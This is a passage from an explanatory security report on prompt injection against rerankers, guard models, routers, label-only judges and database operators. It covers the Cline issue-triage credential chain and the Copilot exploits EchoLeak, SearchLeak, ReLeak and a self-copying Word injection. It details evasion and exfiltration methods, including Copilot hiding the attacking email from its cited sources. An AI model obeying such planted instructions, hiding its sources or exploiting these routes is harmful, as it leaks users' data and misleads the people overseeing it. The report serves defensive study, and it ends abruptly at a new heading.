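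*Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025), which introduced RAF, had reported clear gains with it. In tests on four other models, RAF moved products to average positions between 2.4 and 5.3 in a list of ten, where chance would give 5.5. A product with an average position of 4 can still usually miss a top-three recommendation, so the choice of success measure probably explains some of the gap. The models and products also differed.

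The exact percentages from the pipeline study may not apply elsewhere. Qwen3-8B was the reranker, the generator and the model the researchers optimised their attacks against. They chose it partly because earlier work had shown it was vulnerable. They also tested only product search, using titles and short descriptions without the ratings or sales figures that a real shop might consider. A seller in this study wants attention for a real product, whereas a dishonest supplier wants the mailbox to repeat a false account number. The supplier might get its text retrieved more easily, because it can copy a question that users are likely to ask.

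### Rerankers trained only to score

Many systems use a cross-encoder instead of a general-purpose model. A cross-encoder is a smaller model trained to read the question together with one passage at a time (pointwise) and return a relevance score. It has no written instruction for an attacker to override.

Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, tested two cross-encoder rerankers, MiniLM and ELECTRA, fine-tuned on ordinary examples from each dataset. They planted five documents per question. The search returned 100 candidates, and the reranker kept five. An attack succeeded if the generator gave the attacker's false answer. On Natural Questions, with Llama 3 8B as the generator, MiniLM cut the success rate of a prompt injection attack from 67.2% to 2.4%, and that of PoisonedRAG, which copies the question into the planted documents, from 72.6% to 34.8%.

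The reranker is probably only partly responsible for the result. Yang and colleagues also appended the question to every candidate before scoring, which removes much of the advantage a candidate gains by copying it. The training examples came from the same dataset as the test questions, and a company would need comparable examples of its own.

An attacker who expects a reranker can do much better. Yang and colleagues had a language model write confident, focused paragraphs that opened with the false answer. These succeeded 63.0% of the time against MiniLM, although the attacker had no access to it. When the attacker did have access, changing about five characters per document raised the rate to 72.2%. MiniLM still gave some protection, since the unedited paragraphs succeeded 91.8% of the time in a system with no reranker.

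*When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern. Adding a reranker and splitting documents into passages together cut the success of three earlier attacks from 84–96% to 12–37%. Splitting hurts an attack that relies on the whole document, because each passage may contain only part of the false claim. The researchers then wrote documents whose passages each made sense alone and scored well with a similar, publicly available reranker, and success returned to 89–96%. Splitting would not affect a false invoice short enough to fit in one passage.

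The protection can also be modest from the start. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), a cross-encoder reduced the rate at which planted documents reached the top ten from 84.6% to 73.2%, and a larger one to 68.4%. The larger reranker was slightly safer, unlike most of the general-purpose models in the replication.

These studies used different tasks, so they don't compare the two kinds of reranker directly. Still, a company worried about commands hidden in invoices has good reason to choose a cross-encoder over a prompted model.

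### Screening models read hostile text too

A screening model, often called a guard, labels text as safe or malicious before another model acts on it. The guard also reads text the attacker wrote, so the attacker can look for wording that the guard mislabels.

The results for guards are usually given as an F1 score, which combines precision P, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall R, the share of attacks caught:

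F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Yin and colleagues tested three existing guards against their seven product-search attacks. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 scored 95.6% on the fixed command, which looks like a typical injection. It scored 0.5% or less on CORE-review, CORE-reason and TAP, the three attacks that worked best in the full pipeline. The other two guards, Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard, did poorly on most attacks.

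Prompt Guard detected attacks much better after further training. Yin and colleagues trained it on attacked and clean descriptions from 104 queries and reported an F1 of 97.3% in their introduction (96.9% in the detailed results). The test queries were new, but the seven attack methods were the same as in training, and nobody revised an attack to evade the guard.

The test also contained as many attacked descriptions as clean ones. With one attack for every nine clean descriptions, F1 fell to 81.2%, and about 29% of alarms were false. These figures imply the guard flagged roughly 4% of clean text. If one invoice in a thousand were hostile, the same rates would produce more than 40 false alarms for each attack caught. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a comparison of seven detectors, similarly warns that a single F1 score does not show the harm done by blocking legitimate input.

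Some detectors seem to learn the surface features of attacks. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) tested probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal values. A standard probe flagged 80% of clean texts that closely matched attacks and 98% of harmless look-alikes. Adding such examples to the training data and changing the classifier cut these rates to 17% and 11%, and the new data accounted for most of the drop.

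Scores on known attacks are weak evidence of how well a defence will work against an attacker who adapts to it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) beat 12 published defences. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

Repeated attempts also help attackers get past added defences. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026), attack success rose by 8–40 percentage points across four defences and two models when the attacker could try again. On one model, most of the increase remained even when the attacker never saw the responses, so a mailbox that sends no automatic replies might still be vulnerable to repeated attempts. The attackers in this study were users seeking forbidden answers, and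 the size of the effect could differ for attacks sent through invoices. A defence that checked both the input and the output did best.

An imperfect guard can pass uncertain cases to a more expensive model or a person, as *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) suggests. This works only if the guard has low confidence when it is wrong. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) ran missed injections against live models and found that guards had let through most of the attacks that worked. The guards had often rated these attacks as safe with high confidence, and so would not have passed those on for review.

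### When a fallible screen still helps

A screen that misses many attacks can still be worth having if it can only block and nothing downstream trusts its approval. Suppose a share a of attacks would succeed without the screen, and the screen misses a share m of those. If everything else stays the same, the new success rate is

a × m

Since m cannot exceed 1, the screen can't raise this rate. An attacker who learns to evade it completely succeeds only as often as they would without it. A reranker can raise the rate, because it can move a planted passage up the ranking as well as down.

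The benefit of a screen can disappear if people or programs check less because it is there. Suppose the person who approves the mailbox's draft entries catches nine in ten false ones, so 10% of attacks succeed. Adding a screen that misses 20% of attacks would reduce this to 2%, if its mistakes were unrelated to the reviewer's. If the company then let invoices that passed the screen skip approval, 20% of attacks would succeed, twice as many as before the screen. A reviewer who checks less carefully after seeing a "safe" label would cause a milder version of the same problem.

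Blocking can also do harm by wrongly removing the genuine supplier record from the search results, which leaves a false invoice with less competition. The company can reduce this risk by screening only text that outsiders can write and exempting its own verified records. It should also send blocked invoices to a person instead of deleting them, or false alarms will leave honest suppliers unpaid. The screen doesn't need access to the accounts or the ability to send messages, and if it had those privileges, a successful attack on it could do more than get one invoice through.

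A check that only blocks can be ordinary code instead of a model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine arrangements with more than 20,000 attacks that adapted to the responses. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the application code, which checked each response before the user received it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The task suited a filter unusually well because the operator had put the secrets there and knew what to look for. The mailbox could use a similar check for already verified bank accounts, but not for a new supplier's first invoice.

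A screen judges whether a document's content is dangerous when the system stores it, but no screen can judge some text, such as a false account number. For such text, *Utility Under Attack* (2026) proposes that the system decide at retrieval how far to trust the document compared with the other results. The mailbox could then give an invoice less weight than a bank record that suppliers cannot edit.

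## What can go wrong when a model routes, triages or labels incoming data?

The mailbox's router reads each invoice and returns only a destination. A sender who manipulates it chooses which model, queue or person handles the invoice next, but hasn't yet changed any answer. How much this matters depends on how the destinations differ and what else the router can do.

### Sending easy questions to a cheaper model

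Many companies use a router to save money. A small classifier gives each question x a difficulty score S(x), and ordinary code compares the score with a threshold τ:

R(x) = weak model's answer if S(x) < τ, otherwise strong model's answer

The operator sets τ so that a chosen share of normal traffic, ε, goes to the strong model. If the strong model costs c_s per question and the weak one c_w, the average cost is

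ε × c_s + (1 − ε) × c_w

If one model costs 10 cents per question and another costs 1 cent, splitting the questions evenly between them lowers the average from 10 cents to 5.5. An attacker who pushes every question over the threshold sends them all to the more expensive model and removes the whole saving.

Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025), in *Rerouting LLM Routers*, attacked four open-source routers by putting a short sequence of tokens in front of each question. To find a sequence, they started with one token repeated, tried 32 replacements at a random position, kept the version that scored highest, and repeated this up to 100 times. They ran the search on an empty question so that the same sequence could go in front of any question. Each search took about half an hour or less on a single graphics processor.

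Across four routers and three sets of test questions, adding the sequences to the start of questions moved 73–100% of the weak model's questions to the strong model and none from the strong model to the weak one. Plain instructions to treat the question as complex worked badly, which suggests that these routers respond more to learned signs of difficulty than to instructions. The strong model usually answered normally despite the odd prefix. On school maths problems, accuracy rose from 44–50% to 63–67%, so a customer could use this attack to get the better model at the cheaper model's price.

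The attack also worked on routers the attacker had never seen, though less consistently. Sequences made for one open-source router and used on another moved between 16% and 82% of multiple-choice questions to the strong model. In late 2024, Shafran and colleagues tried 40 of their sequences on three commercial services, using 72 open-ended questions.

| Service | Normal routing | Effect of the added sequences |
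|---|---|---|
| Unify | 49% to GPT-4o | Moved 79–91% of the weak model's questions up and raised the cost about 1.7 times |
| NotDiamond | 82% to GPT-4o | Moved 15–21% of the weak model's questions up |
| OpenRouter | 96% to Llama-3-70b | Nine sequences moved every question to GPT-4o, at over eight times the cost, and the rest did nothing |

These services may have changed in the two years since. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) describes a newer attack that does not rely on chance to transfer to the target router. The attacker trains a copy of the router from its observed behaviour, then runs the search on the copy.

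A router that keeps learning from its own traffic can also go wrong gradually. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) warns that an attacker who sends many chosen questions might bias the next round of training. The warning is based on how such routers are built, not on an experiment.

### Higher bills, worse answers and weaker safeguards

*RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested three harms on the same four routers: raising costs, lowering the quality of answers, and bypassing safeguards by sending harmful requests to a model that refuses less. The routers chose between a strong model, GPT-4o, and a weak one, Mixtral-8x7B, and normally split the questions evenly between them.

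The table shows the share of questions that the attack switched to another model in the intended direction. The first figure in each pair is for an attacker who could see the router's scores, and the second is for one who had GPT-4o write a readable prefix from features that typical hard or easy questions have in common. Zhang and colleagues say this second attacker had no access to the router, but they used the four routers under test to help pick the sample questions.

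| Router | Higher cost (maths) | Lower quality (maths) | Weaker safeguards (harmful requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT classifier | 99% / 90% | 74% / 39% | 23% / 14% |
| Matrix factorisation | 99% / 63% | 95% / 77% | 92% / 63% |
| Similarity ranking | 90% / 79% | 71% / 18% | 45% / 10% |
| Fine-tuned Llama 3 | 86% / 41% | 10% / 30% | 9% / 36% |

Getting a question sent to the stronger model was usually easier than getting it sent to the weaker one, probably because almost any strange text makes a question look harder. On one set of multiple-choice questions, an attack meant to send traffic to the weaker model instead cut that model's share from 50% to 32.5%.

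The attack did a lot of damage where it worked. With the matrix factorisation router, the score on maths problems fell from 38 to 15, and the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer rose from 43% to 73%. Zhang and colleagues also cite a 2025 report that adding "Respond quickly" to a harmful request sent it to a less secure model behind OpenAI's GPT-5. If the report is right, a plain phrase worked on a commercial router even though plain instructions had failed on the research routers.

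For the first two harms, Zhang and colleagues imagine an attacker who intercepts other people's questions and adds text to them, which is hard to do. A supplier who writes the invoice doesn't have to intercept anything, but it's less clear what the supplier would gain. Running up the company's bill is just a nuisance. Reaching the weaker model would be more useful if that model were easier to fool, but the experiment measured refusals of harmful requests, not resistance to injected instructions. In the reranking experiments, larger models were generally more vulnerable to injection, so the supplier might do better with the strong model.

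The proposed defence, also called RerouteGuard, is a small model that sits in front of the router. It compares each new question with four ordinary ones, judging each time whether the two are of the same kind, and blocks the question if at least three of the four don't match. On a set of simple questions, the three attacks succeeded 86–100% of the time without the defence and never with it. Each check took about 9 milliseconds. Having four routers vote didn't help, because the same prefixes fooled most of them.

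The guard may perform less well in practice. The prefixes in the test were new, but they came from the same three methods as those in the training data. Attackers who could also use the guard's internal gradients succeeded 26–32% of the time, although seeing only its scores did not help them. The paper gives the false-alarm rate as under 2.5% in one place and under 4% in another. The guard was right on 96% of genuinely hard questions, so it would block about one in 25 of the questions the company bought the strong model to answer.

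A spending limit for each sender would cap the first harm without a detector. Shafran and colleagues similarly suggest looking for users whose questions reach the strong model unusually often.

### Models that return only a label

A mailbox router is more likely to sort by topic or risk than by difficulty. TypeSafe's Jev, which returns a decision instead of text, was built for such tasks. It takes the developer's question and the outsider's content in separate fields. This is a little like a parameterised query, except that the same model still has to interpret the content to answer.

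The separation does seem to stop injected commands. In *FlipJev*, Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) added common prompt injections to emails, including a forged copy of Jev's answer format. None of them changed a correct decision in 10,240 paired tests.

A program then searched for text that would change Jev's answer. It built text of up to 32 tokens from a list of about 110 ordinary words, appended it to a document, and read the probabilities Jev returned. In each round it made 64 variations and kept the 16 best. A search of 2,000 queries took about two minutes and cost about ten cents. On nine collections of documents, such as news stories, patents and court decisions, the program turned a confident, correct "yes" into a "no" for 58 of 180 documents (32%).

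One suffix can work on many documents, which is more worrying for a company that receives thousands of similar ones. When Liu and colleagues scored each candidate on ten documents, the best suffix for each collection reversed the decision on 114 of 264 documents it had not been scored on (43%). A neutral note of the same kind reversed none. Most of the suffixes were garbled questions about whether the negative answer was accurate, with no command and no mention of the document's subject. Adding an instruction to treat the content as untrusted made no difference for the five that fit this pattern most closely.

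A supplier couldn't normally query the company's own copy of the question, but could open an account with TypeSafe and practise on a different question. Suffixes reused on a new collection and a new question worked 18% of the time on average. The abstract emphasises the best case, a single suffix that reversed the answers for 90–100% of the documents in five other collections. Even an 18% success rate would be useful to a supplier who wants the model to answer "no" to "Does this invoice change the supplier's bank details?"

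In *Nudge the Judge*, Luo, Ji and colleagues (2026) inspected 356 popular open-source projects that use the model Jev and found 228 in which outside content could reach one of its decisions. For each test case, a second model wrote misleading text for the field an outsider controls, then revised it after seeing how the program behaved. In one trading program, planted web content lowered Jev's confidence in some bad news from 0.70 to 0.16. The program required at least 0.5, so it discarded the news. The program's decision changed in 81.5% of the 2,273 test cases.

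The paper classes 98.6% of these changes as potentially unsafe. Nearly all of the unsafe cases (92.5%) are "information contamination", meaning roughly that the program relied on tainted information. Only five cases involved access control and three involved financial decisions. The decisions were easy to change, but most of these programs weren't deciding anything as serious as a payment.

On ten of the applications, the attack changed the decisions of two general-purpose models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, 61% of the time each, compared with 80% for Jev. The comparison is unfair to Jev because the attack text was developed against it. Putting delimiters around the outside content was the best of seven defences, lowering the rate of changed decisions from 78.7% to 68.9%. Paraphrasing the content first raised the rate slightly.

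*Poisoned into Action* (2026) argues that changed decisions, security violations and losses of service are different outcomes and should be counted separately. A false "complaint" label on an invoice delays the supplier by a few days, while a false "already verified" label might cost the company the invoice amount. The paper also shows that results depend heavily on the ordinary code around the model. Changing how one workflow handled an empty set of sources raised the number of correct runs on clean data from 44 to 56 out of 60, with no extra model calls.

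### How an issue title could reach Cline's release credentials

If a model that routes data can only choose a label, the only mistake it can make is choosing the wrong one. The coding tool Cline used a model for the same kind of job, but that model could do much more than choose labels.

Cline is open source and has about five million installations. People report bugs by opening issues on GitHub, which hosts its code. On 21 December 2025 the maintainers added an automated job in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 read each new issue, analysed it and replied. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the job by opening an issue. The job copied the issue's title into the prompt and gave Claude tools to run shell commands, edit files and fetch web pages.

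In *Clinejection* (2026), the security researcher Adnan Khan, who publishes as adnanthekhan, explains how an attacker could get from an issue title to Cline's software releases:

1. The title persuades Claude to install a software package, and the installation runs the attacker's code.
2. That code fills the repository's cache, where GitHub keeps files that later jobs can reuse. Once the cache exceeds 10 GB, GitHub deletes the oldest entries.
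3. The code then stores altered files under the names that Cline's nightly release job expects.
4. The nightly job loads these files and runs them. It holds the tokens for publishing Cline, so the attacker can copy them.

The triage job's listed permissions let it read the code and write to issues, but not change the code. However, Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that it shared a cache with the release job, because GitHub lets any job in a repository use the cache even if the job's settings never mention one. A reviewer who checked only the listed permissions would have missed the shared cache. The software registries also accepted the nightly tokens for production releases.

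Khan demonstrated the first step by opening issues in a copy of the repository, using his own Anthropic account. Claude ran his code in every attempt. He had used the cache technique successfully in other projects, but for Cline he presents the rest of the chain as something an attacker could do.

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and wrote three more times over the next five weeks without a substantive reply. On 9 February he published it. Cline removed the job within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens, but someone deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry from which people install Cline's command-line version, and left the exposed one active. The next day an anonymous person emailed Khan and claimed to have working credentials. Khan passed this on, and Cline told him it had replaced everything.

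At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), the public advisory, records one change to the package, a script that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program that users had not asked for. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later. Cline checked every release since December and found no others that were unauthorised. The editor extensions that most of its users have were not affected.

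An outsider certainly had the token and used it, but how they got it is only a reasonable inference. Khan found failures in the nightly release job between 31 January and 3 February that looked like the work of his own published cache-poisoning tool. He calls the triage job the most obvious way in, but says it is unclear whether the intruder used it. The post-mortem describes what an attacker could have done, but doesn't identify a hostile issue. The case is good evidence that the design was dangerous and that someone stole a credential, but weaker evidence that they used prompt injection to do it.

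To sort issues, the model had to read each issue's title and description and pick from a list of labels, and ordinary code could have attached the label. Cline's job also replied to people, which might justify reading the source code, but neither task required a shell. Khan recommends removing the tools for running commands and changing files, and Cline says that any future version will be read-only with no shell.

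With those limits, a hostile title could still have produced a wrong label or a strange reply, but it couldn't have filled a cache. Cline also stopped using caches in its release jobs and gave up long-lived npm tokens, so that a hijacked triage job could reach less. The mailbox's classifier needs the same scrutiny. If it runs on the same server as the payment software and shares its temporary folder, its privileges go beyond returning a label.

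### Asking a model about every row

Companies also use models to label records they already hold. A semantic operator is a step in a database query that a language model carries out according to a written description. An accounts department could ask for every invoice from last year "that mentions a change of bank details". The database runs the model on each row and keeps the rows where the model outputs "yes". Other semantic operators extract a value, assign a category or summarise a group of rows. Systems such as LOTUS and ThalamusDB offer semantic operators.

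The query is fixed, so an invoice can't change its structure, but it can influence the model's answer about its own row. A false "no" is hard to notice because the filter's output doesn't include the rows it removed. The Jev results suggest that a supplier could append the same few words to every invoice and expect some to get a false "no".

Running a model on every row is expensive, and so these systems usually put several rows into one prompt. Yasser, Dorbani and Mhedhbi (2026), in *Factorized and Vectorized Execution*, describe the usual method, which writes the rows out as a table beneath one shared set of instructions. In the notation used earlier for prompts, s is the instruction and x₁ to x_b are the rows:

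p = s ⊕ x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ … ⊕ x_b

Suppose the company has 10,000 invoices of 200 tokens each and an instruction of 400 tokens. Sending one invoice per prompt takes 6 million input tokens. With 20 invoices per prompt, the company sends the instruction only 500 times, and the total falls to 2.2 million.

The saving has a security cost. When each invoice has its own prompt, a hostile one can distort only its own result. In a shared prompt, it sits next to 19 others, and its text can affect what the model reports about them. A dishonest supplier might use this to have a competitor's invoices flagged as suspicious. If a share h of the invoices is hostile and the system groups them at random, the chance that an honest invoice shares its prompt with at least one of them is

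1 − (1 − h)^(b − 1)

When a prompt holds 20 invoices, the chance that an ordinary invoice shares it with a hostile one is about 2% if one invoice in a thousand is hostile, and 17% if one in a hundred is. These figures measure exposure, not successful attacks. Yasser and colleagues studied cost and accuracy but did not include an attacker. The nearest evidence comes from the reranking experiments, where a hostile passage could often outrank the other passages in its prompt.

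Even when each prompt contains only one row, a query can put text from several strangers in the same prompt. In an example from Yasser and colleagues, a query finds chains of three research papers in which each cites the next, and uses a model to identify the technical terms all three share. Every row contains the titles and abstracts of three papers, so whoever wrote one of them could use its abstract to change what the model reports about the other two. If hundreds of papers cite that paper, joining the tables copies its abstract into hundreds of rows.

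Yasser and colleagues propose saving money by writing each repeated value once instead of listing every combination. A hostile abstract would then appear only once, but it could probably still affect just as many combinations, since the model has to apply that copy to each of them.

### Hidden prompts in papers and applications

Research papers and job applications are a natural target for this kind of attack because the writer wants a particular verdict and can guess that a model may help reach it. Murray's test of PhantomLint included some CVs and research papers whose writers had tried this, but it didn't measure how common such attempts are or whether they work.

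Hidden prompts addressed to a reviewing model are usually requests for a favourable review. The experiments on Jev suggest that a direct request is not the strongest attack on a model that returns only a decision. One of the collections Liu and colleagues tested consisted of complete research papers, about which Jev had to answer a question on computer science. Commands had no effect, but a suffix about 0.5% as long as the paper reversed the decision on half of the previously unseen papers.

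That question was about subject matter, and judging whether a paper is good is less clear-cut. Jev was earlier found to resist attacks better on rule-based tasks than on overall judgements. If that holds here, verdicts on quality could be easier to change.

Liu and colleagues also had Jev judge logs of AI agents' actions for safety. In the output of one of the agent's tools, they placed a false note saying that a reviewer had found the actions safe. The note changed 9 of 30 "unsafe" verdicts to "safe", while filler text of the same length in the same place had almost no effect. In a submitted paper, the equivalent would be an invisible line saying that an earlier reviewer had verified the proofs.

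An editor who reads both the paper and the model's report may notice that they don't match. The risk is greater when the model decides which papers an editor reads or which applications reach a recruiter. When places are limited, a successful hidden prompt also takes a place from an honest competitor, even if the model judges each document separately.

### When model output becomes a database query

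A model can pass text from an invoice to a database in two ways, and the long-standing defense against SQL injection works for only one of them.

When a model extracts a value from an invoice, such as the supplier's name, ordinary code may put that value into a query that a programmer wrote in advance. If the name contains SQL commands, the model may copy them unchanged. This is ordinary SQL injection, and a parameterised query stops it. But programmers can easily forget that the model's output is as untrusted as the invoice, because it comes from the company's own software.

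In the harder case, the model writes the whole query, so parameters offer no protection. For example, an employee asks how much the company spent on toner last year, a model turns the question into SQL, and a tool runs it. The employee is honest, but the model may also see sample rows from the database to help it choose columns, some containing text written by suppliers. A sentence planted in an invoice's comment field could lead the model to add a table of salaries to the query, or to leave out the condition that limits the result to one supplier.

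It still helps to accept only a small, predefined part of SQL, as suggested earlier. A checker can reject any query that changes data or names a forbidden table. Running the queries from a database account that can read only the tables the employee may see adds a limit that holds even if the checker has a mistake.

Both still let the model write a permitted query that answers a different question from the one the employee asked. If the planted sentence makes the model add up paid invoices and skip the disputed ones, the SQL is valid, the account is allowed to run it, and the employee gets a plausible total. The company could show the employee the query, but someone who needed a model to write it may not be able to tell what is missing.

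## How have these weaknesses combined in deployed products?

Workplace assistants combine a search system, a generator and often several tools. Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, answers an employee's questions using their email, files, internal websites and Teams chats. Anyone who can email the employee can add to what Copilot searches, just as a supplier can add to the invoice mailbox.

*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025) explains that an attacker can steal data from a language model system that can read private data, also reads text from the attacker, and can send data out. A vendor can stop the theft by removing any one of these conditions. Willison had already seen attacks of this kind in a dozen products.

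### EchoLeak: one email and a trusted Microsoft server

Willison was commenting on a report of the same name by Aim Labs, the security company research department that discovered the vulnerability. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains how a single email could make Copilot leak data. "Zero-click" means the victim doesn't have to open the email or click on anything, though they do have to ask Copilot a question.

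Microsoft screened incoming text with classifiers trained to detect indirect prompt injection. Aim Labs got past them with an email written as if its instructions were for the human recipient, with no mention of AI or Copilot.

Copilot then had to retrieve the email. A short message on one subject would match only a few questions, so Aim Labs wrote a long one that the system would probably split into passages. Each section of the email began with a heading on a topic employees often ask about, such as onboarding or leave, and then repeated the instructions. Ravia calls this "RAG spraying".

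Aim Labs had also considered a subtler method: randomly changing a passage's spelling to move its embedding while keeping the text readable to the generator. In one older OpenAI encoder, such changes lowered the cosine similarity between a text and its altered copy to as little as 0.7, less than the similarity between a phrase about greeting cards and one about the philosophy of science. But nobody outside Microsoft knew which encoder Copilot used, or whether it used one at all, so Aim Labs couldn't tailor the changes to it. Guessing the questions was enough without them, as it was in the experiments on copied questions.

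The retrieved email contained an instruction for the model to pick out the most sensitive information in its context. This could include the chat history, any files Copilot had fetched for the question, and details such as the user's name. The sender had no right to read any of it, but Copilot did, so this is an example of the confused deputy problem. Ravia proposes a narrower term, "LLM scope violation", for untrusted text that makes a model use trusted data without the user's consent. A rule against this would be hard to enforce because many legitimate tasks also combine untrusted text with trusted data, such as when an employee asks Copilot whether an invoice matches the company's order.

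Getting the data out took the most work. Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, a notation that a web page turns into links and images. If an answer contains a link with a secret at the end of its address, the owner of the linked site can read the secret in the server's log. Microsoft's software removed outside links but missed those written in a second Markdown notation, which puts the address on a separate line. The filter and the page therefore parsed the same text differently, a mismatch much like the parser differentials in PDFs.

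Aim Labs then replaced the link with an image, which a browser fetches without a click. The browser would load images only from approved sites, which included Microsoft's own services but not the attacker's server. One Teams address would fetch any outside page on request, so the browser contacted Teams, and Teams passed the secret to the attacker's server. The email also contained an instruction to its "recipient" never to refer to it, which Copilot followed by leaving the email out of its answer's sources.

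According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft finished the patch in May. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, call it the first real-world exploit of its kind, meaning that it worked on a deployed product, not that criminals used it. Microsoft told Aim Labs that no customers were affected. Ravia doesn't describe the fix, but it evidently didn't stop Copilot from following instructions in outside emails in general, since the same team got instructions in by email again the following year.

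### SearchLeak: a link that typed the question

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (15 June 2026) describes a one-click attack on Copilot's enterprise search. The attacker sends an employee a link to Copilot's search page with a question included in the URL. When the employee clicks the link, Copilot treats the attacker's text as the employee's request.

The attacker therefore didn't have to plant a document or get it to rank highly. In the example mailbox, a link like this would let an outsider write a question for the staff question box and submit it under the login of whoever clicked. The box had seemed fairly safe because it requires a staff login.

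Copilot then searched everything the employee was allowed to read. Varonis lists emails, meeting details, private files and one-time codes for logging in to other services. An attacker who also had the password could use a stolen code to enter an account unrelated to Copilot, but only before the code expired.

The data left through two familiar kinds of web bug. One was a race condition (the result depends on which of two operations finishes first) in the code that is supposed to remove dangerous HTML from an answer before the browser acts on it. The other was server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets someone else's server to send a request. Here the server was Bing's, which the browser trusted. Bing had already been on the list of approved image sources that Ravia printed a year earlier.

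ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click*, a notice from Thailand's national computer emergency team, describes the attack as a research demonstration with no reports of active exploitation. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) classifies it as command injection, which could describe either the link or the HTML in the answer. The fix left at least one other route through Bing open, which Aim Labs' researchers reported to Microsoft within three months.

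Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) explains that the severity ratings also differed. Varonis called the flaw critical. Microsoft gave it 6.5 out of 10 because the victim has to click, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 after judging that no user interaction was needed. A company that decides what to investigate by score alone could treat the flaw as medium or high, depending on which score it used. Victims may have been easily persuaded to click, since the link led to a genuine Microsoft page.

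The Next Web reports that the same researcher, Dolev Taler, had earlier used a one-click attack of this type on the consumer version of Copilot. Microsoft patched the consumer version in January 2026, but its enterprise search was still vulnerable to the technique months later.

### ReLeak: three new ways out

Cato Networks bought Aim Labs' parent company in September 2025, and the team is now called Cato AI Labs. On 3 December 2026 it published three more zero-click attacks on Copilot, which *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents as a sequel to EchoLeak. Each attack begins with an unread email that Copilot retrieves while answering an ordinary work question. All three got past Microsoft's injection classifiers, and they differ in how they send the data out.

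| Way out | Why the existing control failed | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| An image in the answer | The browser's list of approved sites covered the request to Bing, but not Bing's own request to the attacker | 15 November |
| A link in a file that Copilot creates | The browser's rules don't apply to servers that process the saved file | 11 November |
| Code that Copilot runs | The code could get around the settings that were meant to keep it off the network | 17 September |

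In the file route, Copilot put the confidential data into a link inside a new document and saved the document to the company's cloud storage. Tamilselvan (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaws Allow Zero-Click Data Theft*, reports that a request carrying the data reached the attacker's server one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, although nobody had opened the file. The attack worked with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. The researchers think the request came from an automated link checker, which probably exists to protect users from bad links.

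The third route used Copilot's code interpreter, which runs programs the model writes. Microsoft says it runs them in isolated virtual machines with no traffic in or out. But part of the isolation Cato encountered was proxy settings, which tell a program how to connect, and code inside the machine could remove them. A block in the network itself would have worked regardless of what the code did. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) gives the flaw's score as 8.6, and Microsoft rated the flaw critical.

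Copilot never fetched anything that the employee wasn't allowed to see. The permission checks worked, but they control only who can read a file, not where its contents go afterwards. Tighter permissions would still have limited the loss, because an assistant can't leak a salary file that its user can't open.

Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026 and knows of no affected customers. Faisal quotes the team as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato has a commercial interest in saying this because it sells AI security products, but the sequence of attacks supports the claim. The patches seem to have blocked particular routes for getting data out, while the model's tendency to follow instructions in a stranger's email has persisted through at least two rounds of fixes. Each tool Microsoft added to Copilot, such as file writing or code execution,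 also gave the researchers another possible route to try.

### A Word document that copies its own instructions

Blocking data exfiltration doesn't stop attackers who aren't trying to steal data. *Context Collapse, Part 3* (2026), a post by Håkon Måløy on the blog En Klype Salt, describes an attack on Copilot for Word that changes documents and spreads through them.

An attacker hides instructions in a document that someone later uses as source material. Copilot treats them as part of the user's request, alters the new document, and copies the hidden instructions into it. In Måløy's example, an employee drafts a financial report using a market analysis from a compromised website, and Copilot changes the company's own figures in the report. When a colleague uses that report to write another one, Copilot alters the new report and copies the instructions into it too, although the original analysis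 is no longer involved.

The hostile text doesn't have to be retrieved by a search, because the employee picks the source document. After the first copy, the text comes from a colleague instead of a stranger. A rule that treats outside files as untrusted and internal ones as safe would stop the first step but none of the later ones. In the invoice mailbox, a supplier's text could spread the same way from an invoice to a spending summary and then to next year's budget.

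Måløy reported the attack to Microsoft on 6 March 2026. A new editing feature went live on 3 April and blocked the original wording. Måløy confirmed this on 9 April, but the same day he got the attack working again with a different task, manipulating financial figures. On 14 July Microsoft moved the feature to a newer model, GPT-5.5. The next day he reproduced the spreading attack with the even newer GPT-5.6. He published on 28 July, 144 days after his report, and withheld the exact wording. The flaw was still open.

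This was also a demonstration, and Måløy worked on it with Microsoft. After both changes, Copilot could still read the source document and edit the new one, as it must to do its job. The attack would therefore fail only if Copilot ignored the hidden instructions, and it still followed them. Måløy advises users to review source documents first and to check Copilot's output. Reviewing the source is of limited use against text that a person can't see, but checking the output might catch a changed figure.

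### Atlassian Rovo: a setting that left the exit open

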